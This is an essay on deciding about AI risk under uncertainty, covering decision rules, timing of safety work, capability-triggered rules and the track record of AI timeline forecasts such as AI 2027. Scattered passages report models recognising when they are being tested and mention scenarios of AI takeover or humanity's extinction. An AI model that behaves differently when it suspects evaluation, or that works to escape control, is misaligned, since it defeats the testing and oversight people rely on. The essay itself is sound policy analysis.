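In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher working on AI risk assessment suggested that people start by working out how high the risk would have to be to change a given decision. If the threshold is 2%, two people who put the risk at 5% and 50% don't need to settle their disagreement to make that decision.

Sometimes people can't reach even that much agreement. Planners use the term *decision under deep uncertainty* when the people deciding don't know, or can't agree on, how their choices lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each one matters. In these cases, planners look for a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures instead of the best policy for the most likely one.

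A small example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Zero is the value of a world where AI turns out to be safe and nobody has taken precautions. A catastrophe lowers the value by 100. Preparing for one lowers the value by 1 but halves the damage. Halting AI development prevents the catastrophe but gives up benefits worth 30.

| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Worst result | Largest regret |
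|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −100 | 0 | −100 | 70 |
| Prepare | −51 | −1 | −51 | 21 |
| Halt | −30 | −30 | −30 | 30 |

Calculating *expected value* requires a probability. If the chance that AI is dangerous is *p*, carrying on loses 100*p* on average, preparing loses 1 + 50*p*, and halting loses 30. At 1%, the losses are 1, 1.5 and 30, so carrying on is best. At 10%, they are 10, 6 and 30, so preparing is best. Preparing is best for any probability between 2% and 58%, and halting is best above that.

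The *worst-case rule* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that option is halting AI development, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion.

*Minimax regret* also ignores probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its result is than the best possible in the same circumstances. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is to halt and lose 30, so preparing, which loses 51, has a regret of 21. If AI is safe, the best choice is to carry on, so halting has a regret of 30. Under this rule, the best option is the one with the smallest maximum regret, which is to prepare.

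In this example, only people who use expected value and put the danger below 2% should carry on. The 5% median from the AI Impacts survey and the worried group's 20% in the 2023 study both lead to the same choice as minimax regret. The sceptics in that study, who put the danger at 0.12%, would prepare only if the loss from preparing were less than 0.06 instead of 1. Someone can therefore argue, without settling the probability, that a precaution that works and has a small downside is worth taking over a very wide range of estimates.

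Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities, but its answer still depends on the estimated losses. If halting caused a loss of 20 instead of 30, halting would be the minimax-regret choice. The answer can also change when an option is added that nobody takes, which many people find odd. Suppose engineers could build an automatic shut-off for AI that would limit the loss to 5 if AI were dangerous, but would cause a loss of 60 through false alarms if it were safe. The largest regret from preparing is now 46, because the shut-off would have done that much better in the dangerous world. The largest regret is still 30 for halting and is 60 for the shut-off, so halting becomes the choice.

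### When caution forbids everything

A more serious criticism of worst-case reasoning, and the usual one, is that someone who refuses any action that might end in catastrophe will often have to refuse inaction too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this point about strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible danger, even though regulation can be dangerous too.

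Carrying on with AI development might lead to extinction. But halting it might leave the world without a vaccine that AI would have found in time, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions are likely to raise the risk. Preparing can also fail, so a strict rule against risking catastrophe would forbid all three choices in the table.

The worst-case rule would at least pick one of them, but perhaps not the one its supporters expect. Suppose that preparing halves the *chance* of catastrophe instead of the damage, and that halting carries a small risk of causing its own catastrophe. The worst results are now −100 for carrying on, −101 for preparing and −130 for halting. The rule selects carrying on, because every choice might end in disaster and carrying on adds the least to the loss. It ignores any reduction in the chance of disaster.

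Supporters of precaution can sensibly avoid this by counting only credible disasters, but deciding which disasters are credible takes at least a rough judgement of probability. People arguing from uncertainty therefore still need such judgements, though "well above one in a million" is much easier to defend than "12%".

### The evidence dilemma

Official scientific bodies describe the problem in terms of evidence and mostly omit P(doom). The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments may lock in ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations, and over 30 countries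 and international organisations nominated advisers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN released in July 2026, similarly warns that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it.

Evidence arrives slowly, partly because tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. Companies keep much of what they know private. A major law usually takes years to pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

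Both halves of the dilemma have already come up in practice. Some governments tied safety requirements to the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers then found that they could make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't capture. The other half came up in 2025, when several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A critic who rejects every published P(doom) could still think the companies were right to act without proof.

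Which side of the dilemma a government should err on depends on how much harm each mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A requirement to report accidents produces evidence and is fairly easy to repeal, so the case for introducing one early is strong. Shutting down a line of research is harder to reverse because the researchers will move to other work. Bengio and colleagues also present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. A government can check a policy against all four without deciding which is the most likely.

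### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write that report, and Narayanan advised on it. The three have since set out their own position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on the technology.

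Kapoor and colleagues criticise two other views. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI development. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the first group ignores the trials and the second accepts them as they are. They think it is more useful to ask how to make testing faster while keeping it safe.

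There are good reasons why hospitals take their time. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay on the same theme, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a tool for detecting sepsis that the software company Epic had found accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. (It was a far simpler system than the models of 2026, so it says more about hospitals than about what AI can do now.)

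Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against the risks, with alignment as only one part. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. The resilience measures that Bengio and colleagues list include strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. Such measures pass the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024, that a policy should be worthwhile even if the existential risk is negligible. Protecting power grids, for example, is worthwhile because hackers already attack them.

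One reader proposed the opposite test, whether these measures would also be enough if the risk is high, and it is less clear that they pass it. A sturdier power grid would help against terrorists using AI, but much less against a superintelligence that could outthink the people defending it. In the earlier table, preparing halved the damage. If it prevented only a tenth of the damage, preparing would be the best choice only for probabilities between 10% and about 32%, and halting would be the choice under minimax regret. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out that AI could start to improve itself rapidly. They plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' first papers. If later papers are good enough to publish, the case for relying mainly on resilience will be weaker.

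People who disagree about all of this still agree on some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) with Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*. The article supports keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers more transparent, having independent auditors check their work, and preventing companies from letting AI improve itself without outside monitoring. The last measure would restrict companies, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard a government would have to justify it to the public. The government could argue that nobody knows how such a process would go, without first persuading anyone that the chance of doom is 10%.

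## Whether the date changes what should be done now

Someone can agree that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and that society should spend something on preventing that, without agreeing that the spending should start this year. The possibility of a catastrophe some day is a reason to do the preventive work in time, but it supports starting now only if the work takes a long time, the deadline might be close, or an early start makes later work more productive.

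### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord called people's difficulty in seeing distant problems clearly nearsightedness. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might then become clear that some other risk was more serious, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that the researcher should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

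Later workers may also be richer and better equipped. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A sceptic who debated the subject online with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, found waiting very tempting for this reason, and added that people could do plenty of useful work once they saw what the dangerous systems looked like. The history of AI gives this view some support. The design behind today's language models is only about nine years old, so nobody in 2014 could have studied how such models go wrong.

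Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building up the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. An early change of direction helps more than a late one, and people who acquire skills early can use them for longer. Recruits also bring in more recruits, so Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research does need to start early, because it has to happen in stages and hiring more people later can't make up for the delay.

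That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. Even someone who still expects it then should, on Ord's schedule, now be moving towards direct research. Researchers are also less nearsighted than they were, since they can experiment on systems that may well resemble the dangerous ones.

### Problems that take longer than the warning

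Dai's case for starting early doesn't depend on AGI being close. In the same debate, Dai admitted to knowing of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades. But the safest approaches to alignment seemed to Dai to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more. If so, people who waited for a clear ten-year warning would have almost no hope of finishing in time.

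The argument depends on how long the work takes compared with how much warning people get. With ten years' warning, people could put off a problem that takes five years to solve, but not one that takes 100. Extra money shortens the work only if many people can do it at once. Ord was less sure about this point than about the others, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Philosophy may be different, since philosophers have argued about some of these questions for more than 2,000 years. That supports Dai's view that the questions are slow to solve, but it also makes it doubtful that another 50 years would be enough.

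The sceptic didn't expect philosophy to help much. Dai replied that it could at least complement the engineering that would come later. AI companies now hope that AI will speed up safety research, which could mean that work that would otherwise take a very long time gets done quickly. Lifland (2026) takes those plans into account in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and still doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

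Dai also questioned whether saving money would do much good. Once the danger is obvious, many others will want to fund research, but too few people will be able to do it. Researchers who stay out of the field now don't increase the number available later.

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord says uncertainty about the date is very unlikely to resolve until events are upon us, when only hurried responses will be possible. He worries that ministers who hear about the uncertainty will choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

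### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

In 2015 almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that it might still be better to work on the early scenario, because people can see more clearly what would help if AI comes soon. Fewer people will also have worked on the problem by then, so each extra person makes more difference.

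Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and compared the value of a little extra work on each:

value of soon work / value of later work = (p<sub>soon</sub> / p<sub>later</sub>) × (n<sub>soon</sub> / n<sub>later</sub>) × (r<sub>later</sub> / r<sub>soon</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how well people can aim work at it today, and *r* is the total work everyone will have done by the deadline. Returns diminish because, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so one extra unit is worth about 1/*r*.

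The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. But the individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

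The formula also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work attracts more work and so keeps growing. On the median estimates, that model makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between, and took the two results together as a weak reason to do more about early arrival.

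An example with invented numbers shows how a funder could use this. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late, and other people will have put 100 researcher-years into safety by the early date or 1,000 by the late date. The value of the next researcher-year is the scenario's probability divided by its total work, which is 0.2 / 100 = 0.002 for the early scenario and 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.0008 for the late one. The funder should start with the early scenario, where the next researcher-year does 2.5 times as much good, though this advantage shrinks as more work goes into that scenario.

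| Researcher-years the funder can add | Best number for early arrival | Best number for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 680 |

After the first 150, the funder should keep 20% of everyone's combined work on the early scenario, to match its probability. The early scenario starts with only about 9% of the work, so the funder should add to it first as long as its probability is above about 9%.

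Recruitment could give the late scenario priority over the early one. A researcher-year spent training students is worth more than the first researcher-year of direct work on the early scenario if it leads to more than 2.5 researcher-years of useful work on the late one.

The formula fails for very short deadlines. It implies that work becomes ever more valuable as the time left shrinks, but if AI were coming next month, people could do almost nothing useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI is two to ten years away, and that direct work is probably most valuable towards the nearer end of that range. More time would let people build up resources and understand the problem better.

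### Planning for both dates

In 2026, Ord advised governments, universities and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He worries about people who already work on AI risk because he suspects that some have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date, though he admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

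Ord points out that by 2035 the US will have had at least two more presidential elections, the leading AI companies may have changed, and China may have its own advanced chip industry or may have invaded Taiwan. If advanced AI arrived that late, plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would have lost much of their value, but slow projects such as starting a research field, training students or rising through a government department would have had time to work.

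Ord's examples are encouraging. Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago he hadn't heard of AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was then trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it. But these projects succeeded, and a fair test would also include ones that failed.

A slow project loses less than people might expect. Ord's five-year book, for example, keeps 80% of its expected value. But AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours doing some of it immediately. Weighing both points, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

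In one published reply, the author agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The author puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The author also thinks that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, that early arrival is more dangerous, and that people work better on problems that feel close.

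The difference in probabilities is enough to change some decisions. Suppose a book would be worth 100 if it came out in time, while a quick project would be worth 60 and would certainly finish. With Ord's 20% chance that AI arrives first, the book is worth 80 and the author should write it. With the reply's 50%, it is worth 50 and the quick project is better. (This treats the two forecasts as if they were about the same event. A book might still be useful for a while after AI had automated AI research.)

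The reply's other main claim is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. In the example above, if half of each early researcher-year also counted towards the late scenario, the first early researcher-year would be worth three times as much as a late one instead of 2.5 times. The claim seems plausible for security and for testing current models. It is less plausible for work that relies on a particular AI design, which may be obsolete in ten years. The author is most open to an exception for work on making the future go well in ways other than avoiding catastrophe, which may do more good on longer timelines.

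### Does the debate about dates matter?

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most of what needs doing is the same whenever AGI arrives. His list included better risk assessment, more coordination between developers, basic safety research, serious regulation, and getting competent people into companies and governments. He drew on his experience at OpenAI, where colleagues had been confident that AI's ability to produce language and images would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this hadn't helped them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

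Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a sharper version of the argument in 2025. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth following. She has seen people drop promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out worse. They forget that a project can do good before its benefits peak. A project that would do equal good in each year from 2027 to 2031 would still deliver three-fifths of its benefits if AI arrived at the end of 2029.

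Sorting some common proposals by date shows how far this argument goes.

| Action | If powerful AI is three years away | If it is 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of current systems | Useful | Useful, partly as practice |
| Put technically skilled people in government | Useful | Useful |
| Improve the best existing safety methods | One of the best options | Much of the work may be obsolete |
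| Develop theory that applies to any kind of AI | Probably too late | More valuable |
| Encourage school pupils to enter the field | Too late for nearly all of them | Could greatly enlarge the field |
| Halt frontier development at once | Might buy time just before the danger | Gives up decades of benefits |

The first two rows support Brundage. The next three match objections from the essay's readers. One safety researcher would scale up existing methods with five years left, look for new concepts with ten, and build up the field with twenty. Others said timelines affect career advice all the time, because policy careers take longer to have an impact than technical ones.

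The last row is a problem for Elmore, who recommends a pause as sensible across many scenarios. A pause still makes sense if AI arrives sooner than expected. But if the danger is decades away, an immediate halt gives up far more, and safety researchers would spend those decades without the more advanced systems they need to study.

The date generally matters more when an action is expensive or slow to pay off. Another of Brundage's readers pointed out that if a measure is useful only when AGI comes within ten years, doubling the chance that it does doubles the measure's value. A government deciding whether to collect accident reports can ignore this, but a foundation thinking of spending most of its money has to take it into account.

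Brundage accepted that plans for one year and for 100 years would differ, but thought the reasonable range was narrower. At the time, one could describe it as probably this century but probably not in the next few years. In 2026 the range includes next year, so the argument is now weaker.

### Rules triggered by capability

Governments can avoid some of the argument about dates by tying safety rules to what AI models can do. A safety law that takes effect in 2030 would come too late if dangerous systems arrive in 2028, and would be a needless burden for 20 years if they arrive in 2050. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules under which a developer whose model has a dangerous capability must delay the model until a matching safeguard is in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its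 developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. Someone who expects such a model in 30 years can accept the same rule as someone who expects it in three.

The rules don't have to be perfect at the start. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He suggests that companies release rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products.

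Dario Amodei's proposals for US law follow similar lines. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the leading companies. It also calls for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and doesn't propose any values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

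None of these rules depends on a forecast, but the urgency of passing them partly does. In the earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave AI's drastic acceleration since about the summer as one of two reasons for slowing down. Someone who expected that acceleration to fade soon could support the same rules but see no hurry to pass them.

People who agree that capability should trigger action can also disagree about which action. Amodei opposes a general pause. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also uses a capability threshold, and would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, whereas making the risk very small would probably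 take many years.

Agreeing on whether AI has reached a capability can be as hard as agreeing on a date. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

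OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while models below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. But OpenAI says it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit on the score could be too strict or too loose.

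Testing for dangerous abilities directly has its own problems. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework also lets it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, which is a weakness of any voluntary trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of basing the law on features of particular models, which go out of date quickly.

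Even a perfectly measured trigger might come too late. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares stopping only when a model looks dangerous to braking only near the edge of a cliff. The brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Dai's argument also applies here, because if a safeguard takes three years to develop and people can see the dangerous capability coming only one year ahead, they have to start two years before the warning.

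Some of this preparation can begin without any agreement on dates. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so people who thought it was too early to act could sign. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, similarly favour steps that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be overblown. Such steps may still do harm, because a government that has the tools might use them too soon. One of Brundage's readers also warned that regulations tend to drift from their original purpose and serve whoever lobbies hardest.

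## How dated predictions about AI have fared

Rules tied to capability don't require anyone to be right about the year, but a campaigner who says that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2027 will be proved right or wrong by the time that year ends. A probability can't be proved right or wrong in the same way, but it can be scored against what happens. With enough scores, we can compare people who name dates with people who spread their probability over many years.

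### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Here are the scores for two people forecasting whether human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2027:

| Stated probability | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
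|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The bold forecaster gave human-level AI by the end of 2027 a 90% chance, and the cautious one gave it 30%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the result favours the cautious forecaster by 7 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 70% chance and the bold forecaster gave it 10%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then lean strongly towards the cautious one. If it does arrive, the result favours the bold forecaster by 3 to 1. Neither result would refute the less accurate forecast, since outcomes with a 10% or 30% chance sometimes happen.

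The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. Suppose a campaigner believes an event has a 30% chance of happening but says 90% to get attention. If 30% is right, the campaigner's score will average 0.57 (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81), compared with 0.21 for saying 30%.

A bare date is less informative than either forecast because it doesn't show how sure the speaker was. It also doesn't separate near misses from large ones. "AGI in 2027" is equally false whether AGI arrives in January 2028 or in 2090. Tallies of hits and misses also leave out how confident the forecasters were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That record is respectable if the report's authors thought each prediction had an even chance, but poor if they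 were nearly sure of each one.

### Forecasts that can't lose

"Nobody knows when it will come, and it could be soon" is compatible with arrival in 2027, in 2077 or never. The statement may well be true, but no event could count against it, so its defenders get no credit when it survives. (Someone who gives every question a 50% chance is in a similar position, and scores 0.25 every time.)

Adding a probability to a dated prediction is of limited help in judging it later, because a low probability is nearly impossible to discredit by waiting. In 2016, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. If it has not arrived by then, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance and a sceptic who said 1% will have given it 99%, so the result would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. If it has arrived, the result would favour the 10% forecast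 by 10 to 1.

A checkable version of the uncertainty framing would define the milestone, give a probability of reaching it by each of several dates, and add predictions about the next year or two. The table illustrates this by scoring two invented forecasts. The bold forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 95% by 2030 and 99% by 2035. The broad forecaster gives 15%, 30% and 50% for the same dates. Each figure in the table is the average of three Brier scores, one for each date.

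| When AGI arrives | Bold forecaster | Broad forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 2029 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2033 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| After 2035 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

A forecast with a wide range is not always more accurate. The broad forecaster would do badly if AGI came in 2027, and would do almost as well as the bold forecaster if it came two years later than the bold forecaster expected. The broad forecast is clearly better only if the delay is longer than that.

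### Early predictions that came too soon

The best-known dated predictions in AI, which sceptics have long quoted, failed by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

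In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was, which looks more like habit than a judgment based on evidence. They also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

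Lists of failed predictions also overrepresent people who expected AI soon. By 2012, a 1970 prediction of AI "within 20 years" could have failed, unlike a prediction of "not for 100 years". People who expected too little of AI appear on these lists only once the technology has exceeded their predictions, which has started to happen.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions that have since been settled, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

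| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four depend on how fast language models were improving, so the true figure is much lower.

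The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so their errors weren't simply due to timidity. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it still cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

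These results give little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions, such as those about benchmarks in 2024, and their estimates of the long-term risks to 2100.

A later survey drew people who took rapid progress much more seriously. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (a forecast of 40% against a best result of 40.7%). They were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% against 81%). Respondents expected the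 combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People with short timelines thus underestimated how fast AI would make money and overestimated how fast the public would start to worry. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results could not show which timeline was better.

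### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is much easier to check than most warnings about AI because it describes events almost season by season. It starts with clumsy personal assistants in mid-2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then builds models that are especially good at AI research and uses them to automate much of its coding in early 2026. China pulls its AI projects together that summer. AI surpasses every human at coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow down in time to keep control.

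Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it described the following years so well that a reader could take it for a slightly garbled history of them. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent assessment. A good record on a scenario's early years is encouraging, but the later years depend on an unprecedented feedback loop in AI research.

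Two models supported the dates. One extrapolated the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would master a research engineering benchmark, then added time for the parts of a real job that the benchmark leaves out.

A blogger who writes as titotal attacked the mathematics in June 2025. One version of the first model assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total is

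5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Any number of doublings fits into 50 months, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length in about four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. Titotal argued that the authors had too little evidence for a curve with such powerful effects. The authors kept an accelerating trend but accepted that a graph they had circulated didn't properly represent their model.

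The year in AI 2027 was earlier than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year. His median had been 2027 when the team began writing, and he later said that setting the story a year later would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications.

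### How the press reported it, and how the forecasts moved

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. Lifland and colleagues complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. They also objected that others, including the Independent, had compared the team's old most likely year with a new figure closer to a median, and that some had attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

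eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) described the authors as "backpedaling" from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous AI research. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by between two and three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The authors accept some of the blame, because they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently. Putting a year in the title can't have helped.

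Their forecasts had moved much further in the opposite direction before anyone was writing headlines about them:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

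The 2018 figure was reconstructed later from a forecast Kokotajlo made on Metaculus. Lifland's first forecasts gave late dates partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety are biased towards short timelines. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median ten years earlier. In July 2025, after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, he moved it two years later.

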